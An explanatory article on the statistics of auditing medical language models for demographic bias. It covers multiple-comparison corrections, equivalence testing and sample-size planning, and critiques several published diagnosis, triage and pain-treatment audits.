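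GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed every version three times from a written description of the images and three times from the images themselves, with each of three prompts. A basic prompt asked for the most probable diagnosis, a "self-consistency" prompt told the model to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results, and a "chain-of-thought" prompt told it to think step by step. This produced 123,552 responses in total.

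The comparisons between groups used generalized estimating equations (GEE), so the repeated runs should not have inflated their statistical significance. However, the intervals around each group's accuracy are about as narrow as 858 independent answers would give, although the answers came from 286 cases. Each combination of model, input and prompt had six racial comparisons among men, six among women, and four comparisons between the sexes.

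| Comparisons | Number | Expected to be significant by chance | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 216 | 10.8 | 10 |
| Sex | 72 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Total | 288 | 14.4 | 14 |

Horiuchi and colleagues found only as many significant results as we would expect from fair models, yet they concluded that the models "exhibited racial and sex biases in diagnostic radiology".

They explain that the study was exploratory and that a correction might have hidden real differences. That is a fair reason to list uncorrected results as leads to follow up, but not to conclude that the models are biased. They also acknowledge in their limitations that the study might overestimate bias.

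None of the 14 results would have survived correction. The smallest p-value in the tables is 0.02, above the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 0.0024 for the 14th of 288 results. Correcting only within each block of six racial comparisons would not have changed this. Real differences tend to produce a few very small p-values. This audit had none below 0.015, although 288 independent tests of fair models would produce about four by chance.

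However, the tests were correlated. This leaves the expected number of false alarms at 14.4 but makes the actual number vary more, because one unusual score can produce several significant results at once. Gemini was right for 28.9% of Hispanic women when given the images and the basic prompt. That score produced three of the 14 significant results, because it was higher than the scores for White women, Black women and Hispanic men.

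This also weakens the finding that Black patients fared worst. Models were less accurate for them in four of the ten significant racial comparisons and more accurate in one. Two of those four use the same score, GPT-5's 48.4% for Black women. With four groups, one will usually look worst even if there is no real difference between them.

None of this shows that the models are fair. The significant odds ratios lay between 0.85 and 1.19, which for these models means accuracy gaps of about two to four percentage points, and real gaps of that size could be hidden among those due to chance. Fewer, broader tests would have been more likely to find them. A single test for any difference in accuracy among the four racial groups, run for each combination of model, input, prompt and sex, would have meant 36 racial tests instead of 216.

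### Did step-by-step prompting help?

Ten of the 14 significant results came with the basic prompt, four with self-consistency and none with chain-of-thought. Horiuchi and colleagues suggest that step-by-step prompting may therefore reduce bias. Each prompt had 96 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about five significant results with each. If the comparisons were independent, a fair model would have less than a 1% chance of producing none.

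Here too, the significant results were clustered. Each prompt was tested with six combinations of model and input. At least one significant result appeared in four of the six combinations with the basic prompt, two with self-consistency and none with chain-of-thought. If four such combinations were placed at random among the twelve for the basic and chain-of-thought prompts, all four would fall under the same prompt about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that the two prompts differ, because the difference was noticed only after the results were known.

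Counting significant results is also the wrong way to compare prompts, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. The statistician Andrew Gelman described this mistake in *the difference* (2005), and his later post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives an extreme example. Two identical experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 have results 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, which are 1.53 apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each result, so the results differ by only about 1.1 standard errors.

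The same check is possible for the radiology study. For GPT-5 on images of female patients, the odds ratio for Black against White patients was 0.90 with the basic prompt (p = 0.0496) and 0.95 with chain-of-thought (p = 0.40). Only the first is significant, but the difference between the two estimates has a p-value of about 0.5 if they are treated as independent.

Most of the other significant results do not differ significantly from their chain-of-thought counterparts either. Three clearly differ, but each time the gap reversed direction instead of shrinking. For example, when Gemini worked from text, its odds ratio for White women against White men was 1.16 with self-consistency and 0.89 with chain-of-thought. Removing a bias should bring the ratio close to 1, whereas random variation can put it on either side of 1.

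A few such differences are expected. The 14 results stand out because they were extreme, and extreme results are usually less extreme when measured again. Even if all the models were fair, about four of the 14 would differ significantly from a second measurement.

An auditor can test directly whether the racial gap changes with the prompt by adding an interaction between race and prompt to the regression. Horiuchi and colleagues tested whether overall accuracy changed with the prompt and found that it did not, but they report no such test for the gaps. Step-by-step prompting might still narrow the gaps, but this study gives little reason to think so.

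### Fixing the comparisons in advance

A correction only works if it includes every comparison the auditor made. If an auditor tries 20 comparisons and reports only the one with a p-value of 0.03, there seems to be nothing to correct. The *evalci* library by Chandrahas partly prevents this by correcting for all the pairwise comparisons it runs, including any the user leaves out of the report. It cannot correct for outcomes the user tested in another program.

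Preregistration protects more fully against false alarms. The auditor adds the analysis to the written plan and dates it before running the model, so readers can count the planned tests and see which results came later. Planning also keeps the number of tests small. If the hospital names two main comparisons, Black with White patients and women with men, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.025 for each, and keeping 80% power takes only about 21% more cases than testing at 0.05. The hospital can still make other comparisons and label them exploratory.

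The plan should also cover small technical choices, such as the number of random draws and the seed, because an auditor hoping for a finding could otherwise stop at a favourable result. While Young and Matthews were collecting data for their pain audit, one Holm-adjusted p-value fell from 0.064 to 0.044 although its data had not changed. Their program drew 10,000 random sign patterns for each test, and adding another model had changed which patterns it drew. They then increased the number to 200,000 and gave every test its own fixed seed.

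*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) is an example of a planned audit. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles in each field and gave each profile 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two sexes. Five models rated the profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked them in groups of four. The primary test, fixed in advance, was whether the gap between Black and White applicants in hiring reversed between rating and ranking.

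The estimated change in the gap between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The plan also listed 36 comparisons, one for each combination of three fields, four groups and three answer formats. None was statistically significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

Without the correction, the audit would have reported a significant difference in lending. The models rated profiles with Black names 0.045 points higher than those with White names, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074 and a p-value of about 0.002. As the smallest of 36 p-values, it would have to be below 0.0014 to remain significant after the correction. Hiring showed a gap of almost the same size in the same direction, so Vohra and Ravikiran describe the advantage as falling short of the correction threshold and do not call it zero.

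The ranking result for hiring was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one in the aid study. After seeing this, the researchers collected 600 more groups of four profiles, which they reported as an addition, outside the 36 planned comparisons. The gap over all 750 groups was 0.008 ranking positions, with an interval from −0.044 to 0.060.

The study's largest measured effect came from the order of the list. The profile shown first gained 0.094 standard deviations in the ranking, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic gap, though the difference between those two figures could be due to chance. Position in the list therefore mattered about as much as demographics. Young and Matthews, citing the study, mistakenly attribute this effect to the choice between rating and ranking. A hospital that asks its assistant to rank several patients should put each group in each position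 equally often.

Names were the only sign of race or gender, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure whether the models recognized them. The triage questions were also about urgency, not diagnosis.

Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot catch a false alarm caused by an error in how the test was run. One check repeated part of the hiring test with new instructions to see whether wording mattered. Under one version, profiles with Black names scored 0.32 points lower, with an interval from −0.42 to −0.22. That result would have remained significant after a correction for thousands of tests, but it came from a scheduling error that had paired the Black names with weaker applications. On the same applications, the new wording changed the gap by only 0.01 points.

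## What a finding of no difference needs to show

If a comparison gives a p-value above 0.05, the auditor can report finding no significant difference between Black and White patients in the data, but the result does not support the claim that the model treats the two groups equally. A true gap of zero would fit the data, but so would every other gap inside the confidence interval.

Medical statisticians have warned for decades that failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With so few, the trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they were looking for if it existed, the same as the chance of a false positive if there was no difference.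 The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

Running more small studies doesn't help if readers only count how many found a significant difference. In Altman and Bland's other example, only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks found a significant effect, yet the combined data showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Similarly, ten small audits could all find no significant difference even if there is a real gap.

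Under ICH E9 (1998), the international guideline drug regulators use for trial statistics, it is inappropriate to conclude that two drugs are equivalent because a test found no significant difference between them. Researchers who want to show equivalence have to state the largest acceptable difference in the trial protocol, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Auditors who claim that a model is fair can meet the same standard.

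### A perfect score on 45 cases

Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2023), in *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, tested GPT-4 on 45 short, typical cases. A third of the patients needed emergency care, a third a routine appointment and a third only self-care. The team then reran the cases with an added sentence such as "Notice that the patient in the vignette is Black." GPT-4 named the right diagnosis in 44 cases when the text gave no race, and in all 45 when the patient was Black, White, Asian or Hispanic.

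Even a perfect score has a margin of error. If a model's true accuracy is p, it will get n cases out of n right with probability pⁿ. The lower end of the 95% interval is the accuracy at which that probability falls to 2.5%, or 0.025^(1/n). For 45 cases this is 92.1%. For the 15 cases in one urgency category it is 78.2%, so a model that misses one diagnosis in five could still get all 15 right. (The paper's abstract gives 78.2% as the limit for the overall result, where 92.1% belongs.)

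Those limits apply to one group's accuracy, but the audit is about the gap between groups. If GPT-4 misdiagnosed the Black patient but not the White patient in 3% of such cases, a set of 45 would contain no such errors about a quarter of the time (0.97⁴⁵). The p-values also match the exact version of McNemar's test, which cannot give a p-value below 0.05 unless at least six cases change in the same direction, a gap of 13 percentage points in a set of 45.

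The triage results are compatible with larger differences. GPT-4 chose the right urgency in 11 of the 15 emergencies when the patient was Black, 12 when the patient was White, and all 15 when the patient was Asian or Hispanic. In four emergencies, it underestimated the urgency for the Black patient but sent the Hispanic patient to emergency care. Ito and colleagues compared each group only with the version that gave no race, and found no significant difference. Comparing the Black and Hispanic patients directly gives a p-value of 0.125, so even a 27-point gap isn't significant with 15 cases. The gap may well be noise, because when the team ran the cases three times, the triage level stayed the same in only 36 of the 45. The data are about as consistent with a serious difference as with no difference.

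The wording became more confident between the paper's results and the press announcement. Ito and colleagues report "no evidence proving" that performance varies by race in their results, then conclude that performance "did not vary". The headline of UCLA Health's announcement, *Conversational artificial intelligence/large language model can accurately diagnose and triage health conditions*, adds "without introducing racial and ethnic biases", and the senior author calls the findings reassuring for patients. The same announcement mentions that GPT-4 may have learned from these cases in training, which could produce a perfect score whatever the patient's race.

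### MedQA-Demog and the 5.7-point threshold

A much larger test can go wrong in the same way. Ahmed and Sadka ran Mistral 7B-Instruct on MedQA-Demog, their set of exam questions with the patient's gender, race or age changed, and compared each kind of variant with the originals.

| Version | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap in points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 543 of 1,272 | 42.7% | – | – |
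| Gender changed | 454 of 1,129 | 40.2% | −2.5 (−6.5 to +1.5) | 0.219 |
| Race added | 458 of 1,129 | 40.6% | −2.1 (−6.0 to +1.8) | 0.293 |
| Age changed | 437 of 1,129 | 38.7% | −4.0 (−8.0 to 0.0) | 0.048 |

After correction for three comparisons, the p-value for age rose to 0.143. Ahmed and Sadka conclude that the model shows "robust demographic neutrality".

They support this with a power analysis. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of 0.427 × 0.573 × (1/1,272 + 1/1,129), or 2.02 points. Multiplying by 2.80 gives a minimum detectable difference of 5.7 points. They argue that because all three observed gaps are smaller, the lack of significance reflects "genuine model stability rather than insufficient data".

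This reasoning is backwards, because the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5.7 points and could easily miss a smaller one.

| True gap | Chance that the study misses it |
|---|---|
| 5.7 points | 20% |
| 4 points | 49% |
| 2.5 points | 76% |
| 2 points | 83% |

These figures are for a single test at the 5% level. With the Bonferroni correction for three tests, the minimum detectable difference rises to 6.5 points.

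If failing to find a significant difference were enough to show that a model is fair, smaller studies would make models look fairer. With only 100 questions in each version, the minimum detectable difference would be about 20 points, so a model that scored 19 points lower when the patient's gender was changed would count as fair.

The argument also confuses true gaps with observed ones. The 5.7 points refer to the true gap, which nobody knows. Before the correction, an observed gap had to reach only 1.96 standard errors, or 4.0 points, to be significant, and the age gap was at least that large. The data also don't rule out a true gap of 5.7 points in any of the three comparisons, because all three 95% intervals extend beyond it.

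The test is even weaker for comparing one race with another. Each race has only about 282 variants, so the minimum detectable difference is about 11.6 points.

Even the observed gaps are hard to interpret, partly because the originals include 143 questions that have no variants. If the model got 89 of those right (62%), it got 454 of the other 1,129 right, exactly as many as after the gender change, so there is no gender gap. If it only guessed on the 143, and so got about 36 right, the gap on the shared questions is 4.7 percentage points. Restricting the originals to the 1,129 shared questions would have shown the actual gap.

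The paper also contains two incompatible sets of results. The main table has 543 correct originals, but a later analysis by difficulty has 330, or 25.9%, about what guessing would produce. Ahmed and Sadka describe the later analysis as a subset, yet its 330 correct and 942 incorrect originals add up to all 1,272. In that analysis, the model kept more than 99% of its correct answers after each kind of edit, and none of the 833 wrong answers became right. They take this as further evidence of stability. But a program that recorded the same letter for almost every question would also score about 25% and almost never switch between right and wrong, so the pattern needs an explanation before anyone can read it as evidence of fairness.

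The paper announces McNemar's test, which would have used the pairing between each question and its variant, but reports no result from it.

### Why power calculated afterwards adds nothing

After a null finding, researchers sometimes assume that the gap they observed is the true one and calculate the study's chance of detecting it. Hoenig and Heisey, in *The Abuse of Power* (2001), showed that this "observed power" is only the p-value in another form. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and higher p-values correspond to lower power. In MedQA-Demog, the p-values of 0.293, 0.219 and 0.048 give observed powers of 18%, 23% and 51%. Every non-significant result has low observed power, so the calculation can't distinguish a good null finding from a poor one.

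It can even mislead a reader who thinks that high power makes a null finding more convincing. That reader would have to treat the age comparison as the best evidence of equality among the three, although it has the largest gap and the smallest p-value.

Hoenig and Heisey similarly object to treating a minimum detectable difference as a limit on the true effect. Ahmed and Sadka did not calculate their minimum detectable difference of 5.7 points from the observed gaps, so it fairly describes how sensitive an unpaired comparison would be. But such a figure is meant for planning a study, and once the model's answers are collected, the confidence interval shows directly which gaps are compatible with the data.

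### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no gap. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is too large, so the auditor needs evidence to conclude that it is small:

1. Before running the model, choose the equivalence margin, which is the largest gap that would be too small to matter.
2. Test whether the gap is below the positive margin, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.
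3. Test whether the gap is above the negative margin, in the same way.
4. If both tests succeed, the two groups are equivalent within the margin.

Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests, or TOST. A simpler way to carry it out is to calculate the 90% confidence interval for the gap, since both tests succeed exactly when that interval lies entirely between the two margins. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because it leaves 5% at each end. The true gap can lie beyond only one margin at a time, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at or below 5%.

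Significance and equivalence are separate questions, and all four combinations can occur. The table uses an equivalence margin of 5 points. The first row is the hospital's original sample of real patients, and the second is its label-swap test, which had 50 discordant pairs in one direction and 30 in the other. The last two rows are additional invented results for 1,000 cases.

| Result | Gap | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
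|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients per group | 6 points | −3.3 to +15.3 | No | No |
| 1,000 cases, split 50 to 30 | 2 points | +0.5 to +3.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 cases, split 41 to 39 | 0.2 points | −1.3 to +1.7 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 cases, split 90 to 30 | 6 points | +4.2 to +7.8 | Yes | No |

The first result is inconclusive, and the hospital should say so. In the second, the assistant almost certainly does a little worse for Black patients, but the difference is smaller than the hospital has decided to tolerate.

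In MedQA-Demog, the 90% interval for the gender change runs from −5.8 to +0.8 points. It extends past −5, so the model fails the equivalence test even with a 5-point margin. It also fails for race (−5.4 to +1.2) and age (−7.3 to −0.7). Analyzed this way, these answers can't support a claim that Mistral is biased or a claim that it isn't.

### How many cases equivalence takes

Suppose the true gap is zero. The observed gap will then fall within 1.28 standard errors of zero in 80% of audits, and the 90% interval extends another 1.645 standard errors on each side. For 80% power, the margin therefore has to be about 2.93 standard errors. Squaring that number before rounding gives 8.56, which takes the place of 7.84 in the formula for detecting a gap:

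n cases = 8.56 × (share of discordant pairs) / margin²

| Margin | Cases in a label-swap test, 8% discordant | Real patients per group, 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 274 | 1,100 |
| 3 points | 760 | 3,040 |
| 2 points | 1,710 | 6,850 |
| 1 point | 6,850 | 27,400 |

Showing that a gap is smaller than 5 points takes only about 9% more cases than detecting a gap of 5 points. Claims of fairness require many cases because an auditor who makes one usually wants to show that the gap is within a small margin.

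A small real gap makes the claim much harder to establish. If the assistant is 1 point less accurate for Black patients and the margin is 2 points, the true gap is only 1 point below the margin. The hospital then needs about 4,950 cases, instead of the 1,710 it would need if there were no gap. Assuming a true gap of exactly zero is optimistic, so it makes sense to collect more cases than the formula gives.

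Repeated runs reduce the number of cases needed, as they do when the aim is to detect a gap. Under the earlier assumptions about variation between cases and between runs, ten runs of each version give a variance of 0.03 per case. For a 3-point margin, the hospital then needs 8.56 × 0.03 / 0.03², or about 285 cases.

Pairing would have helped MedQA-Demog too. If a model with no gap answered exactly one question correctly in 20% of the 1,129 pairs, it would have had an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 3.9 points.

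If the hospital cares only about whether Black patients do worse, it can run just one of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test. This needs 28% fewer cases when the true gap is zero. But the test ignores a gap in the other direction, so the hospital has to decide beforehand that such a gap would be acceptable.

### Choosing a margin

Almost any audit can show equivalence if the margin is wide enough, so the result is only as good as the reason for the margin. No formula supplies that reason, but the hospital can start by converting percentage points into patients. Among 10,000 Black patients, a gap of 3 percentage points means 300 extra wrong diagnoses. If doctors caught most of these errors and 1 in 20 of the 300 caused serious harm, 15 people would be seriously harmed. Clinicians and patients can discuss whether that is acceptable more easily than they can discuss a gap of 3 percentage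 points.

The margin should also depend on the assistant's error rate. A 2-point gap in accuracy raises the number of wrong diagnoses by a tenth if the assistant is right 80% of the time, but by two-fifths if it is right 95% of the time. A margin chosen for overall accuracy shouldn't be reused for missed heart attacks, because each of those errors does far more harm than a typical wrong diagnosis.

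Basing a margin on general rules about effect sizes is risky. Ahmed and Sadka label gaps below 2 points "minimal bias", those from 2 to 5 points "low" and those from 5 to 10 "moderate". They justify these cut-offs with a common convention for the effect-size measure Cohen's h, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But near 43% accuracy, an h of 0.2 is a gap of about 10 points, five times their first cut-off. In their results, the 4-point age gap has an h of only 0.08. They also apply the labels to the observed gaps without regard to uncertainty, so the gender change counts as "low bias" although its 90% interval extends into the "moderate" range.

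The margin should also be narrower than the disparity that prompted the audit. With a 10-point margin, a model could pass even if it exactly reproduced the 7-point difference in painkiller treatment between men and women in the emergency study cited at the start.

When the auditor chose the equivalence margin matters as much as why, because an auditor who has seen an interval ending at 4.8 points can easily justify a margin of 5. If no single margin is obvious, the auditor can also report the smallest margin that the result would meet, so that readers can compare it with their own.

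### A triage test that left the question open

Two studies from 2026 show what careful reporting of a null finding looks like. Neither tested diagnosis.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's consumer health tool within days of its launch. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with test results and examination findings and one without. The team ran each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, producing 960 answers. The conditions combined two races, two genders, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether there was a barrier to care.

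The team tested whether race and gender affected two outcomes. The first was under-triage, meaning advice that was not urgent enough, in vignettes where the only correct answer was to see a doctor within 48 hours or sooner. The second was a change in the recommendation for borderline vignettes.

| Comparison | Under-triage | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Shift in borderline cases | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
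|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients / race not stated | 17.0% / 14.3% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 7.1% / 9.6% | 0.61 (0.27–1.36) |
| Women / men | 17.0% / 14.3% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 9.2% / 7.5% | 1.38 (0.63–3.06) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference, but their interval for race is wide. If the tool under-triages a case 15% of the time, the interval is compatible with a rate anywhere from 8% to 57% when the same patient is Black. According to the abstract, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted, the intervals "did not exclude clinically meaningful differences". In their reply to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the wide interval for race to "sparse events rather than demonstrated equity".

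The under-triage test used only 224 of the 960 answers, and in 35 of those the advice was not urgent enough. Two scenarios accounted for 33 of these errors: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The tool under-triaged the asthma vignette without test results in 15 of 16 conditions, which left almost no room for race to raise the error rate. One reviewer objected that a model isn't really tested 960 times if most of the variations don't affect its output.

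Another weakness of the comparison is that the prompts stated race only for Black patients, while the patients the study calls White had no racial label. An effect of mentioning race at all would therefore look like an effect of being Black, and if the two effects were opposite, they could cancel out.

The design could detect a large effect. When a friend or relative played down the symptoms, the share of borderline answers that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, an increase that remained significant after correction. Race therefore probably didn't have an effect that large on the borderline cases, but it could have had a smaller one.

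Even researchers who understand the problem find it hard to word their findings carefully every time. In the same reply, Ramaswamy and colleagues quote a revised discussion that describes the tool as "showing resistance to sociodemographic biases", which the intervals do not support. The press release, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), lists race and gender among the conditions tested but gives no result for either. It is less informative than the abstract, but it doesn't present a null finding as reassuring.

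### A pain audit that tested for equivalence

Young and Matthews went further in their November 2026 pain audit and ran equivalence tests. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models and made 1,386 comparisons between a White man and patients of other races or the other sex.

For pain ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, they set a margin of 1 point, half the change of about 2 points that patients with chronic pain regard as clinically important. They acknowledge that this margin is generous, because the 2 points describe a change within one patient, not a difference in how a model treats two groups. For the share of answers recommending an opioid, they used a margin of 10 percentage points.

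All 574 differences in pain ratings met the 1-point margin. The table covers the 50 Q-Pain cases, which produced 238 comparisons for each outcome.

| Outcome | Equivalent within the main margin | Equivalent within a tighter margin | Smallest margin that covers all 238 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 238 (1 point) | 237 (0.25 points) | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 229 (10 percentage points) | 170 (5 percentage points) | 16.3 percentage points |
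| High dose recommended | 222 (10 percentage points) | 118 (5 percentage points) | 15.7 percentage points |

The pain ratings are strong evidence of similar treatment on this task, since a margin a quarter as wide gives nearly the same result. The opioid results are much weaker evidence. With a margin of 5 percentage points, half of the dose comparisons fail, and the 229 that passed give little reassurance to a reader who thinks a 10-point difference in opioid treatment is too large to ignore.

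A claim that every difference lies within the margin needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because all 238 tests have to succeed and adding tests can only make this less likely. A claim that particular comparisons passed does need a correction, because each comparison whose true difference is at or beyond the margin has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck.

The six differences that remained significant after correction within a model, all favoring Black patients, show why significance and equivalence need separate tests. Four were in pain ratings. In the largest of these, a model called Beam rated Black women's pain 0.17 points higher than White men's, which is significant but far inside the 1-point margin. The other two were in opioid offers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with written reasoning switched on, offered an opioid to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men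 (95% interval 4.0 to 17.7) and to Black women 10.0 points more often. These differences are significant and not equivalent, and they are about as large as the 11-point gap in opioid treatment between men and women in the emergency study. However, they appeared only when the prompt stated the patient's race. When names indicated race, none of this model's differences in offers exceeded 5 points. No comparison in the study remained significant after correction across all 1,386.

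Whether such a difference favors Black patients depends on the case. More offers look like better care in these 50 cases, since the expert would offer an opioid in all of them, but the same tendency could harm a patient who should not have one.

Some of the equivalence tests are also easy to pass. In the six-case part of the audit, Llama 3.2 3B gave each case one fixed pain rating, whoever the patient was. It met every margin, but Young and Matthews call the result uninformative because the rating never varied. On Q-Pain, 126 of the offer comparisons involved models that offered the White man an opioid almost every time. Three of these failed the 10-point margin, compared with 6 of the 112 comparisons where the offer rate had more room to vary.

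The audit has limits that a different equivalence margin would not remove. Young and Matthews used one prompt wording, one temperature, short structured answers and English text. They also added the equivalence analysis to the first part of the study after a review of their draft. A hospital whose assistant reads long charts and writes free text would have to run its own tests of that system.

Even so, readers can see which differences remain possible. An earlier study of GPT-4 and Gemini by Cameron Young and colleagues (2025) did not allow this. It varied race and sex in 40 real pain cases and found that neither influenced pain ratings or opioid recommendations. Young and Matthews point out that the study did not measure how much the models' answers varied when the same prompt was repeated, and that it is unknown how small a difference the study could have detected.

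### What the report should state

A report of no difference has to give readers enough information to judge which gaps the test could have missed. The table lists what to include, with invented entries for the hospital's label-swap test.

| Item | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| System | The model version, prompt, temperature and provider that its doctors use |
| Task and outcome | Diagnosis from a written history, scored on whether the first diagnosis is correct |
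| Comparison | White against Black patients, with race stated in both versions |
| Independent cases | 285, which two clinicians checked |
| Answers | 5,700, from ten runs of each version, with refusals and failures counted for each group |
| Accuracy | 80.4% for White patients and 79.6% for Black patients, which leaves room for a gap in either direction |
| Noise floor | 20% for each version |
| Gap and interval | 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +2.5, treating the case as the unit |
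| Margin | 3 points, with the clinicians' reason for it and the date they chose it |
| Other comparisons | Every other test the hospital ran, including the ones it considers unimportant |
| Conclusion | Equivalent within 3 points on these cases |
| Not tested | Accuracy on real patients' records, and any group or task not listed above |

If the interval had reached 3.4 points, the conclusion would read: "We found no significant difference, but the assistant could be up to 3.4 points less accurate for Black patients."

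## What published tests have found

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large audits of a medical language model, *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, and several later studies reuse its cases and prompts. They tested GPT-4 as it was in 2023, so their results describe an older version of the model.

In one study, researchers asked GPT-4 to invent 1,000 patients for each of 18 diseases. Of the sarcoidosis patients, 97% were Black and 81% were Black women. Black people and women do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4 exaggerated the difference. When told to avoid bias, it over-represented women and Black patients for every disease.

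One test of GPT-4's diagnoses used 19 cases from NEJM Healer, a training tool for doctors. The researchers chose cases in which race and gender should not affect the list of likely diseases. They wrote eight versions of each case, varying the patient's race and gender, and ran each version 25 times, asking for the ten most likely diagnoses. Changing the patient's race or gender significantly changed the rank of the correct diagnosis in 7 of the 19 cases, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In the case of a teenager with a sore throat, GPT-4 ranked infectious mononucleosis first in every run for White patients, but in only 84% of runs for Black men and 64% for Hispanic and Asian men. In the other runs, it ranked gonorrhea of the throat first.

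No group did consistently worse across the 19 cases, and some changes in rank had little practical importance. For example, when the patient had a blood clot in the lung, panic disorder had an average rank of 7.5 for women and 8.6 for men, but the clot ranked first or very nearly first for everyone.

GPT-4 also recommended advanced imaging about 9 percentage points less often for Black patients than for White patients (p = 0.0017). Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, asked eight models about imaging, using cases from the same training tool, and found no significant difference in any of them, including GPT-4. This does not refute the earlier result, because they asked a yes-or-no question and GPT-4 recommended imaging for most patients, which left less room for a gap. Their tests also treated the groups as separate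 sets of patients instead of pairing versions of the same case, which made a difference harder to detect.

### Fifty cardiac notes, 10,000 answers

*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, by Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, applied the same method to real patients' notes. They took 50 notes from a hospital database, made a male and a female version of each, and ran each version through GPT-4o 100 times. They then compared how high GPT-4o ranked the patient's discharge diagnosis in the male and female versions.

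The rank differed significantly in 11 of the 50 notes after correction. It was worse for the woman in eight and better for her in three. The largest difference was 2.9 places (95% interval 2.2 to 3.6), for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. Its average rank was 9.1 for the woman and 6.2 for the man.

With 100 runs per version, a test can detect very small differences between versions of a single note. In one case of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the correct diagnosis had an average rank of 1.25 for the woman and 1.05 for the man. In a heart attack case, the average ranks were 10.9 for the woman and 10.5 for the man. Since the list had only ten places, GPT-4o must usually have left heart attack off the list for both. The interval printed for coronary artery disease, 0.86 to 0.89, cannot be right because the difference is 0.04. A minus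 sign may be missing, in which case the interval includes zero.

According to the abstract, GPT-4o "less accurately diagnosed female patients with critical conditions". That is true of eight notes, but the study gives little evidence about women in general. If a significant difference were equally likely to favor either gender, 11 such differences would split at least as unevenly as eight to three 23% of the time. If the other 39 notes showed no difference on average, the correct diagnosis would rank an average of only 0.13 places lower for women across all 50 notes.

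The findings on anxiety are more suggestive. In 4 of the 11 notes that showed a gender difference, GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman, as GPT-4 had in the lung clot case. Krieger and colleagues did not check the other 39 notes for this pattern, so its frequency there is unknown.

### Clear and ambiguous eating disorders

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) found the largest differences in diagnosis, reported in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. They wrote clear and ambiguous cases of anorexia nervosa, each in three writing styles. Before each text they placed one of 192 patient descriptions, which varied gender, race, age, income, English proficiency and whether the patient lived in a city, for a total of 1,152 vignettes. Ten model configurations, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model, each had to give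 a single diagnosis.

On the clear cases, nearly every answer was anorexia, whoever the patient was. The ambiguous cases gave very different results.

| Patient in the ambiguous cases | Anorexia | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine (Latino or Latina) | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | about 15% |
| Men | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Women | 17.5% | 37.4% |

McCalla and colleagues write that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" than White patients to receive a diagnosis of depression. This is an odds ratio (6.09, with a 95% interval from 5.13 to 7.24), which is much larger than the ratio of the percentages when an outcome is common. The models diagnosed depression in 62% of Black patients and 24.8% of White patients, a ratio of 2.5. For Latine patients, the odds ratio is 9.57, but the diagnosis was 2.9 times as common as in White patients. The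 differences are still very large, and every configuration diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White patients.

Some of the results contradict human stereotypes. Clinicians tend to picture an anorexia patient as a thin, affluent White girl, and studies have found that they diagnose depression more readily in women. The models diagnosed both conditions less often in women than in men, and diagnosed anorexia most often in Asian patients. However, they diagnosed anorexia in 27.2% of high-income patients and 20.1% of low-income patients, which is consistent with the stereotype.

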